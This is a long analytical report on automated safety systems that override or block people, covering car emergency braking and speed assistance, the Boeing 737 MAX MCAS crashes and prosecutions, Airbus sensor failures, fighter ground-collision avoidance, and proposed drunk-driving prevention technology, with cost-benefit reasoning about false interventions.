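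The two percentages are hard to reconcile. In a fleet of 30,000, 0.2% is 60 cars. If each deactivated AEB at least 11 times, there were at least 660 deactivations, but 0.005% of 12 million trips is only 600. Rounding could explain the difference, but only if almost none of the other 29,940 cars used the switch. It seems more likely that the trip figure leaves out cars that used it ten times or fewer. Those cars could have added as many as 300,000 deactivations, which would bring the share to about 2.5% of trips.

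Either way, hardly anyone in this fleet can have switched AEB off on every trip, as the driver in The Connexion does. The cars averaged 400 trips each, so a single owner who did that would account for two thirds of the 600. This suggests that these Volkswagens did not brake wrongly often enough to make many owners switch AEB off, though some may not have known they could, or may have found the procedure tiresome. It is weak evidence about models with worse brakes.

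NHTSA set the data aside because roads and driving habits differ between Europe and the United States, and the petitioners had not shown that Americans would behave the same way. This is a fair criticism, but the agency did not estimate how much the difference could matter. If American drivers deactivated AEB on 2.5% of trips, and those trips were as dangerous as any other, NHTSA's estimates of the standard's benefits imply about 9 more deaths and 600 more injuries for each model year of vehicles. At 0.005% of trips, there would be about one more injury. The true harm might be higher than either estimate if the people who switch AEB off also drive too close to the car in front.

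A better reason for caution was that the European cars only had to meet the more lenient UN rule. If the stricter American standard makes cars brake wrongly more often, as the carmakers predicted, more drivers will want to switch AEB off. But they would also have better reasons to do so, which strengthens the case for letting them.

The missing American evidence should be fairly easy to collect. Manufacturers can still sell cars with an off switch in the United States because FMVSS 127 does not yet apply, and those that make connected cars could count how often owners use the switch.

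### Speed assistance in Europe

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) uses road signs, a digital map or both to identify the speed limit. If the driver exceeds it, the system gives an alert or limits the car's speed. The EU has required ISA in all newly registered vehicles since July 2024, according to FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026). EU law lets the driver override the system by pressing the accelerator harder. The driver can also switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

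Drivers seem to switch the system off often, although estimates vary a lot. Which?, a British consumer group, surveyed 1,584 UK car owners in January 2025, and 46% of those with speed assistance said they switched it off at least some of the time. In a survey by the road-safety charity Brake, only 10.9% had ever switched it off. The figures may differ partly because Which? based its percentage only on people with the system. Both surveys are British, so they are only a rough guide to the EU.

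Most people in the Which? survey who had disabled speed assistance said they felt they didn't need it, which is not a complaint about accuracy. A driver who has decided to do 120 km/h in a 110 zone may switch off a perfectly accurate system sooner than a faulty one, because the accurate one will activate every time.

Accuracy is still a problem. Which? notes that cameras can pick up signs meant for a parallel road. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for British insurers, found that the system often errs where the limit changes. Carwow's *Drivers are turning off safety systems because they don’t trust them* reports Thatcham's concern that official tests instead measure accuracy over distance. If the limit changes every 2 km and the car always takes 100 metres to update, it has the right limit for 95% of the distance, but the driver sees an error at every change.

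Drivers seem to switch systems off more because they interrupt often than because they act forcefully. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) describes a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 lorry drivers. About 56% did not regularly use lane-keeping assistance, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking, according to trans.info. The article attributes the pattern to systems that intervene actively or warn often. But emergency braking intervenes the most forcefully of the three, and drivers leave it on, probably because it rarely activates. About a third of the drivers had received no training in these systems, so some may also have switched off systems they did not understand.

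Drivers can believe that a system improves safety and still turn it off. In an Australian insurer's survey reported by CarExpert, almost one in five respondents switched off some of their assistance systems, although 59% agreed that such systems made the roads safer. Reducing interruptions may therefore persuade more drivers to leave the systems on than telling them about the benefits would.

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that the European Commission was considering a more forceful version of speed assistance for 2030. Caradisiac's *L’Europe cherche à freiner automatiquement votre voiture* (2026) announced automatic braking in its headline, but its summary used the conditional, which French journalists use for unconfirmed claims. Oslobođenje's *Stiže digitalni policajac u automobilima?* (2026) described a limit on engine power and added that the Commission had made no final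 decision. Later that month, The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (2026) reported, despite its headline, that the Commission was still only "examining" the technology. The Commission does not appear to have confirmed the plan.

If speed assistance misreads a sign, cutting power is less likely than braking to surprise the driver behind. A coasting car might slow by 0.5 m/s², losing less than 4 km/h in two seconds, which would rarely catch that driver out. The main danger would be to someone who loses power halfway through overtaking. If that person could not override the limit by pressing the accelerator, the system would be enforcing a maximum speed rather than assisting the driver.

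### Who gains from a switch, and who takes the blame?

For most drivers, the expected harm is greater with AEB switched off. In the illustrative example, AEB averted $95,000 of harm per 100,000 km, and a typical wrongful stop cost $500. A car would have to brake wrongly more than 190 times over that distance before its owner did better without AEB. But if each wrongful stop happened on a busy motorway and cost $20,000, five would be enough. An owner who has had two such stops in a year may be right to switch the system off, at least on motorways.

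But the owner's choice also affects other road users, who never agreed to give up the protection of AEB. This is the best argument for a ban on switching it off. The argument is weaker when a car's AEB is faulty enough to endanger other people too.

One compromise would be to let drivers switch the system off only at low speeds. GlobalAutoRegs records a 2017 German proposal to allow manual deactivation only below 30 km/h, with AEB coming back on above that speed. This would help with parades and tight manoeuvring while preserving protection in the most violent crashes, but it would not address phantom braking on motorways.

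A switch also gives regulators information. UN Regulation 131, the equivalent rule for lorries and buses, aims to keep false braking rare enough that it doesn't encourage drivers to switch the system off. Regulators can only check this if there is a switch and somebody counts how often drivers use it. NHTSA could allow a switch that takes several steps to use and resets every time the vehicle starts, on condition that manufacturers report its use for each model. NHTSA would then have good reason to investigate any model whose owners often switched the system off. On the present evidence, this seems better than banning the switch completely, though high usage in America would be a good reason to ban it after all.

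However, an off switch can shift blame to the driver whichever way they set it. If they turn AEB off and hit a pedestrian, they can be blamed for choosing to drive without it. If they leave it on after several false alarms and it wrongly stops the car on a motorway, the manufacturer can point out that they knew about the problem and could have switched it off. Insurance adds to the uncertainty. When Brake asked drivers whether their policy required them to keep any safety features switched on, 24% said yes and 33% were not sure.

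If deactivation were banned, a manufacturer could not argue that the owner should have switched the system off, but it could still argue that the driver should have overridden the braking. That argument is reasonable if the car slowed gently for several seconds, but much less so if it lost 27 km/h before the driver could react.

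## What happened when aircraft overrode their pilots?

Airline pilots are better placed than drivers to overrule a machine that acts wrongly, because of their training and because they work in pairs and usually fly several kilometres above the ground. Yet automatic controls on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed two airliners into crashes that killed 346 people. Related faults affected two Airbus aircraft. More than 100 people were injured on one, and the other lost 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) of height.

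All of these systems responded to the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, measured by sensors on the outside of the aircraft. If the angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Pushing the nose down reduces the angle and can prevent a stall, but a system that does this when no stall is near sends a working aircraft towards the ground.

### One sensor on the 737 MAX

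The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and at high angles of attack they tend to lift the nose. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors. When the measured angle got too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to about nine seconds at a time to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on their control columns, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again.

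The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight computers, which took turns controlling MCAS. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, each computer had access to the other's data, but the design did not let it use that data. MCAS therefore relied on a single sensor.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. Mechanics had recently installed the sensor, which DW reports was improperly calibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not fully counter the next few pushes. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa. That aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

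MCAS treated one sensor's reading as certain instead of estimating how likely a stall was, even though the other sensor differed by 21 degrees, which was strong evidence that something had broken. By the time the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX fly again in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors and do nothing if they differed by more than 5.5 degrees. The new version also acts only once each time the angle rises, and weakly enough that pilots can counter it by pulling on the column.

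The change makes missed interventions more likely, since one broken sensor now disables MCAS. It is still a good trade, because B is small and C was the loss of everyone on board. B is small because airliners rarely reach the angles at which MCAS would help, and pilots can fly the aircraft without it.

### Why the pilots could not overrule it

In theory, the pilots could always overrule MCAS by using two cockpit cutout switches that disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. Pilots learn a checklist for using these switches when the stabiliser moves by itself. After the first crash, Boeing reminded airlines that emergency procedures already existed for such situations (Fortune, 2018). The largest American pilots' unions and Lion Air's operations director complained that Boeing had told them too little.

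The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same fault used the switches and landed safely. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash. One was that the aircraft's log mentioned neither the checklist nor the stall warning that had shaken the control column continuously. Mechanics did not fix the fault, and the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had dealt with it.

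That crew also didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. They had to work out what was happening while the column shook and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. The checklist was for a stabiliser that kept moving, but this one stopped whenever the captain used his switches and then started again, so it did not look like the failure they had trained for.

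Boeing assumed that pilots could handle an erroneous MCAS activation, so its safety analysis classified the failure as "major", meaning roughly that it makes the crew's work harder but not unmanageable. Certification rules require more harmful failures to be rarer. A major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, so if Boeing had classified an erroneous activation as catastrophic, MCAS could not have relied on one sensor.

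The classification depended on how fast pilots would react. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, so a pilot who reacted in three seconds would have to undo 0.8 degrees of movement, compared with 2.5 degrees if the pilot let it run. Boeing also had not tested repeated activations in a simulator. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong, though consistent with industry guidelines at the time. Other manufacturers using the same guidelines could have made the same mistake.

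Before the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the pilots used the cutout switches. But the switches disconnected the pilots' own electric control of the stabiliser as well as MCAS's, leaving only a hand-turned wheel connected to the stabiliser by cables. The aircraft was flying very fast with its engines still at take-off power, and the air pressed so hard on the tail that the crew could not turn the wheel. Easing the nose down would have relieved the load, but they were too close to the ground. They apparently switched the electric motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

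The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), an appeals court ruling in the later criminal case, attributes both crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes to MCAS. This explanation fits the Lion Air crash better than the Ethiopian Airlines crash. Telling pilots about an automatic system is not enough if overriding it takes more strength, time or altitude than they have. The Ethiopian Airlines crew might have kept more control by reducing power earlier, but an override is a poor safeguard if it works only when the crew does everything right.

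In December 2018, an internal FAA analysis, later published by a US House committee, estimated that the Boeing 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the aircraft were not modified. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months later.

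### Qantas Flight 72: the wrong moment to trust a reading

Extra sensors help only if the software combines their data well. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers. It had three units supplying data on speed, altitude and angle of attack. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, describes how one unit started sending brief false values while the other two continued to work correctly. Two minutes later, the flight computers pitched the aircraft down.

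The computers had a defence against spikes. When a reading suddenly jumped, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then went back to live data. A second spike at exactly that moment could get through. According to flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, which quotes the investigators, QF72 is the only known case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness caused a pitch-down.

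The captain pulled back on his sidestick and later said it seemed to have no effect at first. The pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, so better training could hardly have helped him overrule it. FlightGlobal reports that the pitch-down threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder one followed nearly three minutes later. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, about an hour after the first pitch-down. At least 110 passengers were injured, but nobody died.

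Airbus redesigned the software to prevent it from happening again. A car averaging 50 km/h would cover 1.4 billion kilometres in 28 million hours. At the illustrative example's rate of ten wrongful stops per 100,000 km, it would brake for no reason 140,000 times. The comparison is rough because the aviation figure covers only one type of error, but it gives some idea of how much rarer people in aviation expect wrongful interventions to be.

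The investigators never found out why the unit produced the spikes. They identified two other flights on which the same kind of unit failed in a similar way without upsetting the aircraft. The redesign did not depend on finding the cause, because the flight computers could be reprogrammed to reject the bad data regardless.

### When two wrong sensors outvote a right one

The Lufthansa A321 that left Bilbao for Munich on 5 November 2014 had three angle-of-attack sensors. Its computers compared their readings and discarded any that disagreed with the other two. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reconstructs the failure from flight recorder data. The plane took off in rain. Eight minutes later, the first sensor stuck at 4.2 degrees, and after another minute the second stuck at 4.6, probably because water had frozen inside them. The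 two stuck readings were close enough that the computers discarded those from the working sensor.

At first this did no harm, because 4.6 degrees is a safe angle at low speed. But an airliner's wing stalls at a smaller angle as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so the software lowers its limit. As the A321 climbed and accelerated, the limit dropped below the stuck readings, and the software pushed the nose down as if a stall were near. Diving makes an aircraft fly faster, which can lower the limit again, so the error could reinforce itself. Europe's aviation regulator warned that in the worst case even pulling the sidestick all the way back would not stop the descent.

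The crew stopped the descent after about a minute but had to keep holding the nose up. Inagaki would call this protection hard, because pilots cannot override it by using more force on the controls. To disable it, the crew had to shut down part of the system that supplied the false data. Lufthansa's maintenance staff, who could see data from the aircraft, first suggested switching off one air-data unit, which had no effect. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that they identified the two frozen sensors 12 minutes later, and that switching off the second unit ended the problem. A summary of the interim report by BFU (2015), Germany's accident investigator, says the crew had to switch off two units. Either way, the aircraft then reverted to simpler controls without the protection, and all 109 passengers landed safely.

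The pilots had height, time and expert help, which the Ethiopian crew lacked. Pen Test Partners, a security firm, points out that the same descent could have ended much worse closer to the ground.

Voting protects against independent faults, but the same weather can block several sensors at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three sensors freezes on one flight in 10,000. If they froze independently, at least two would freeze on the same flight about once in 33 million flights. If one flight in a million also meets weather that freezes two at once, this failure becomes more than 30 times as likely. Engineers who combine a car's camera and radar face the same problem when heavy rain degrades both.

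Pilots would not necessarily be safer without the protection. In July 2012, the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris did not notice that their speed had fallen too far. The sensors were correct, and the same kind of protection activated. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014), from France's accident investigator, the BEA, records no damage.

### A system that waits until the last moment

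The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot much more violently than MCAS did, but has a far better record. When it detects that a fighter is about to fly into the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. This can save pilots who have blacked out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated so much on a target that they forgot the ground.

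The system's designers ranked its requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Taken literally, the designers' ranking would give infinite weight to harm caused by the system. Under the threshold formula, the system could then act only if a collision was certain, and the designers got close to that certainty by having it wait before acting.

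The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It starts the recovery only when the path's margin above the ground is about to disappear.

For example, a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s (720 km/h) loses 100 metres of height a second. If it pulls up at 5 g, about 1 g offsets gravity and the other 4 g curves its path upwards in an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres. The jet loses about 140 metres before it levels out. If it first needs half a second to roll upright, it loses 50 metres more. The computer can therefore wait until the jet is about 190 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to react would have to sound at 390 metres, and a fighter pilot on a low attack run may go below that on purpose.

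The computer acts so late that a conscious pilot who had seen the ground would almost certainly have pulled up already. This delay is evidence that the pilot needs help, and it leaves little room for conflict with what the pilot wants to do. The recovery is also short, and according to Defence Blog, the pilot can override it.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died before the end of that year in crashes of the kind the system prevents, while it saved two others within its first four months. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later case in which it rescued a trainee who had lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre.

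F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* says the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, the highest count reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because that page is older. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of those. If so, the system could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

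These figures measure the benefit but not the number of wrongful pull-ups. The evidence for the saves is unusually strong, though, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have crashed, whereas a driver whose car brakes automatically may well have been about to brake anyway.

Carmakers cannot copy the method completely, because a car's system has to predict what other people will do, while the ground stays where the map shows it. A fighter that pulls up in time misses the ground entirely, and usually nobody is close behind it. In cars, people die when the system intervenes too late, so carmakers still have to trade missed interventions against wrongful ones.

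### Who answered for MCAS?

On 7 January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what Boeing had concealed about MCAS, not how it had designed the system. Two employees had misled the FAA group that decides how much extra training pilots need for a new model. As a result, according to the department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the group based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information.

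On the same day, prosecutors filed a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing admitted the facts and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. The government would drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms. Only $243.6 million of this payment was a criminal penalty (Michigan Public, 2021). More than $1.7 billion went to airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the dead.

Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. He mainly argued that Boeing had made him a scapegoat for failures across the company. The judge in Boeing's case later observed that the government's own account of Boeing's corporate culture agreed with that argument.

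On 14 May 2024 the Justice Department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, and the parties filed the deal on 24 July. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected it on 5 December 2024, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor.

The parties signed the replacement agreement on 29 May 2025. It requires neither a guilty plea nor an independent monitor, and Boeing chooses its own compliance consultant instead. Boeing agreed to a new penalty of $243.6 million, which, with the $243.6 million it had already paid, brings the total penalty to $487.2 million. It also agreed to pay the families $444.5 million and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The new commitments come to $1.14 billion. Boeing spends about 40% of this on itself, although the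 Fifth Circuit loosely refers to the whole sum as fines.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" and that the government's fear of losing at trial was unserious, given Boeing's signed confession. But the law does not allow a judge to refuse a dismissal merely because he disagrees with prosecutors about the public interest.

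Some of the families appealed. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled that the department had respected their rights as victims and that the court had no power to review the merits of the dismissal. The court later refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The agreement lasts two years, and prosecutors can refile the charge if Boeing breaks it.

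Civil cases have cost Boeing far more per victim. It settled most of them on confidential terms, but three reached a verdict, all over deaths in the Ethiopian crash. In November 2025 a jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg. On 13 May 2026 another awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo: $21 million for her own suffering, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for grief (Yamat, 2026, *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old*). In August a third awarded $29 million to the family of Mick Ryan, a UN engineer (CP24, 2026, *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family*). Boeing settled another case, due for trial in January 2026, just after jury selection, according to ch-aviation.

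The three awards average about $36 million, three times the $11.9 million that NHTSA uses as the value of a death in its cost-benefit analysis. The $444.5 million in the 2025 agreement comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 346 victims if split equally. An engineer who estimated C from the criminal penalties alone would therefore greatly underestimate it. But the families who insist on a trial may not be typical, and the amounts the others received in settlements are not public.

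Boeing had accepted liability, so these juries decided only how much to award. The company admitted full responsibility in open court, in front of Mick Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). Other disputes continue. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that investors could not yet sue as a class, and in August subsidiaries of the airline Norwegian were still pursuing a claim that Boeing had overstated the MAX's safety (Law360, *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*).

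None of the criminal rulings or verdicts decided how reliable a system like MCAS has to be. Congress came closer with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Manufacturers of airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The flight manual must describe the system and explain what to do if it malfunctions. The Act also requires safety assessments to use realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

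### What aviation has that road safety lacks

Most of what is known about these failures comes from accident investigators rather than courts. Under international rules, a safety investigation aims to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Indonesian investigators could therefore criticise Boeing's design, the airline's maintenance and the previous crew's log entry in a single report on the Lion Air crash, whereas each party to a lawsuit has a reason to emphasise someone else's mistakes.

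Investigators also look into events that did little or no harm. Nobody died on Qantas 72, yet the Australian bureau worked with French and American investigators and published its first findings within six weeks (ATSB (2008)). The final report took more than three years, so aviation inquiries are not always faster than NHTSA's defect investigations, but airlines did not have to wait for it to learn what had happened. The German bureau reconstructed the flight near Bilbao even though nobody was injured. By contrast, the prosecutor declined to commission even a technical appraisal after Ms Peyrache's crash, which injured people.

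The investigators could do this because airliners carry flight recorders. The A321's recorder showed when each sensor stuck, and at what angle. NHTSA rejected a similar requirement for automatic stops in cars, though Volkswagen reasonably noted that the record might need camera footage. An aircraft's other instruments can reveal that a sensor is wrong, but video may be the only way to show that a road was empty. That is a reason to store a few seconds of video with each hard stop, which should be much easier in new cars than in existing ones.

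Warnings also reach airlines quickly. After the Bilbao incident, Europe's regulator told pilots in an emergency directive how to recognise the fault and which units to switch off. Drivers would gain less from instructions than pilots do, but a notice that their car model tends to brake under gantries would at least let them keep further ahead of the car behind or move out of its way.

Aviation's system of oversight and investigation has failed too. Boeing kept MCAS out of the manuals despite the FAA's oversight, and the second crash happened after investigators had already linked MCAS to the first. American and French investigators criticised Ethiopia's final report for giving too little weight to the crew's performance. The inquiry was independent of Boeing, but may not have been independent of Ethiopia's government, which owns the airline.

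The United States has more than a million rear-end crashes a year, too many to investigate them all. But a small team could examine in detail the recordings from a random sample of a few hundred hard automatic stops, including those that hurt nobody. The sample would show what share of stops were wrongful and which faults caused the wrongful ones.

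## What happens when a machine can refuse to let a person act?

The 737 MAX pilots could at least counteract MCAS. A driver whose car will not start, a doctor whose order the hospital's software rejects, and a customer whose bank is holding a payment have no such option. They have to persuade someone else to lift the block, wait, or find a way around it. C, the harm from a wrongful intervention, then depends largely on how long the block takes to undo.

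### A car that will not start for a drunk driver

The November 2021 law that directed NHTSA to require AEB also directed it to require technology that stops impaired people from driving. The system may measure the driver's blood alcohol, monitor how they drive, or do both. If it detects impairment, or alcohol above the legal limit, it must "prevent or limit" the car's operation. It must also work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any action by the people in the car, so a breathalyser that the driver blows into would not qualify.

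Congress set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for a standard, but required one only if it would meet the usual legal tests, such as being practicable and objective. In January 2024 NHTSA published a notice, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), in which it proposed no standard and mostly asked questions. These included how many false positives the public would accept, whether there should be an override for emergencies, and how soon a blocked driver should be able to try again.

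The notice describes several ways to detect a drunk driver. A breath sensor samples the air near the driver and measures carbon dioxide as well as alcohol. Exhaled breath is rich in carbon dioxide, so the carbon dioxide level shows how much the cabin air has diluted the sample, which helps distinguish the driver's breath from a passenger's. A touch sensor in the start button shines light into the skin and estimates blood alcohol from the wavelengths that reflect back. Cameras and steering sensors check for behaviour such as slow eye movements or weaving.

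All of these systems can mistake a sober driver for a drunk one. Mouthwash, hand sanitiser or a drink spilt on someone's coat can put alcohol in the air, and gloves can interfere with a touch sensor. A camera-based system can confuse a tired driver with a drunk one, though the tired driver may need only a warning and a rest. Steering assistance can also cause a system to miss a drunk driver, because a car that keeps itself in lane will not weave even if its driver is drunk.

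One design in the notice uses a sensor that detects alcohol in the air only to "wake up" the camera system, which must then confirm that the driver is impaired. Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses, as it does with a car's camera and radar.

NHTSA missed the deadline and explained why in a December 2024 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*. No car on sale had a system that would meet the mandate, and the agency was still developing ways to test such systems, including a device that imitates a drunk person's breath. A research programme that NHTSA helps fund expected to have a breath sensor ready for licensing by the end of 2025, and carmakers would then need 18 to 24 months to build it into cars.

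That did not happen on time. NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), says the sensors are still not ready for cars sold to the public and gives no date for a standard. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had rejected, by 268 votes to 164, an amendment to cut off money for the rule (Hoodline, 2026). The mandate therefore stands, but nobody has to comply with it yet. *Car 'Kill Switches' Aren't Coming In 2027* (Hughes, 2026) dismisses social media claims that 2027 models will have government kill switches. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate, points out that NHTSA had still issued no regulations in late October.

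Immature technology is probably the main reason for the delay, but staff losses and a backlog of other rules may also contribute. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, and that in December 2024 it had yet to finish 19 rules ordered by Congress, presumably including this one.

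### How many sober drivers would it stop?

NHTSA uses an estimate that Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. It also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 has an alcohol-impaired driver.

Suppose every car had a system to stop drunk driving that was right 99.9% of the time, for sober and drunk drivers alike. It would wrongly stop one sober trip in 1,000, or about 227 million a year and 620,000 a day. Each day it would also miss about 350 drunk trips and correctly stop about 350,000, so nearly two thirds of the people it stopped would be sober.

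These errors are counted by trip, and someone who drives 1,000 times a year would be stranded about once a year on average. But if the errors come from a medical condition or an unusual face, the same few people would be stranded repeatedly while most drivers never noticed a fault. NHTSA asked how developers could keep the technology from disadvantaging people with disabilities.

In its 2026 report, NHTSA estimates that a 99.9% accurate system would make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both kinds. That is well below 227 million, and the report does not show the calculation. The agency may have assumed that only newer cars carry the system, or that errors happen mainly to people who have been drinking. Either assumption would lower the total. The smaller figure is still large, and NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

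For the system to make ten correct stops for each wrongful one, it could err on only about one sober trip in 18,000.

### Would it still be worth it?

A system that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having, as the illustrative AEB example showed. NHTSA puts the cost of deaths in crashes caused by alcohol at about $165 billion for 2023. Divided among 127 million drunk trips, that makes B about $1,300 a trip. The 99.9% system would make about 1.8 wrongful stops for each correct one, so it would do more good than harm as long as the average wrongful stop cost less than about $730.

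Many wrongful stops would cost much less. If the typical one made somebody late for work and cost $50, stopping 620,000 sober people a day would cost about $11 billion a year, a small fraction of the benefit. This estimate leaves out the injuries that drunk drivers cause, which would make B larger.

The estimate is probably still too favorable to the system, because it assumes that everyone the car stops stays off the road. Some drinkers would ask a sober friend to press the sensor and then drive themselves, or would take an older car. If half of the drinkers drove anyway, the break-even cost would fall to about $360.

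The average also doesn't show the worst cases. NHTSA mentions a person stranded late at night, exposed to crime or bad weather, and a camper who has to escape a wildfire. Both have been drinking, so even a correct reading can lead to a harmful block. The camper may be in less danger driving drunk on an empty forest road than fleeing the fire on foot. The agency asked whether an emergency override should limit the car's speed, and how to stop people from using it routinely. A speed limit seems a good compromise, since drivers could still escape a fire but would find the override frustrating for getting home from a bar.

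The threshold matters as much as the sensors' accuracy. Nearly two thirds of deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes involve a blood alcohol level of at least 0.15 grams per decilitre, almost twice the usual legal limit of 0.08. NHTSA is considering a first phase that would stop only drivers above 0.15, whom sensors can more easily distinguish from sober drivers.

The first phase could keep up to $107 billion of the $165 billion benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that it cut wrongful stops from 227 million to 20 million a year. Lowering the limit to 0.08 would then prevent another $58 billion of harm but cause 207 million more wrongful stops, so it would be worthwhile only if each of those cost less than about $280. The first phase would be worthwhile even if each wrongful stop cost $5,000. However, a driver at 0.12 might assume that driving is safe because the car starts. The agency raised the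 same concern about people just under 0.08.

Retests would help with errors that pass quickly. If a sober driver could try again at once and the second error were independent of the first, wrongful blocks would fall from 620,000 a day to about 620. Drunk drivers could also try again, so the number missed would roughly double, from 350 a day to 700. That would be an excellent trade-off, but in practice a second reading a minute later will often repeat the first mistake because the sanitiser is still on the driver's hands.

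Stopping a moving car is riskier than keeping a parked one from starting. NHTSA warns that another vehicle may hit a car that stops in its lane. The same classification error that delays a sober driver by ten minutes in a car park could cause a crash on a motorway, so the system should need much stronger evidence before it acts there.

Public support could vanish quickly if errors were common. In a survey described in the 2024 notice, 65% of respondents agreed that all new cars should have a sensor to stop drivers over the limit, but the statement they agreed with didn't mention errors. Most cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many owners disabled the interlock, and before the end of 1974 Congress had barred NHTSA from requiring it. Federal law still lets owners disable safety equipment in their own cars, but dealers and repair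 shops may not do it for them.

### Interlocks that courts order

Hundreds of thousands of American drivers have a device in their car that prevents the engine from starting until they pass a breath test. A court or licensing authority may require this device, called an alcohol interlock, after a drink-driving conviction. It usually blocks the car at an alcohol concentration of 0.02, a quarter of the legal limit for other drivers. NHTSA says 44 states require interlocks for repeat offenders, offenders with high readings, or all offenders. The agency cites research finding that such laws reduce the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes.

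MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) gives the campaign group's count of starts blocked by interlocks. That count may be higher than the number of journeys prevented, because a driver who fails the test may try again several times. Nobody can tell from the count how many readings were false without following them up.

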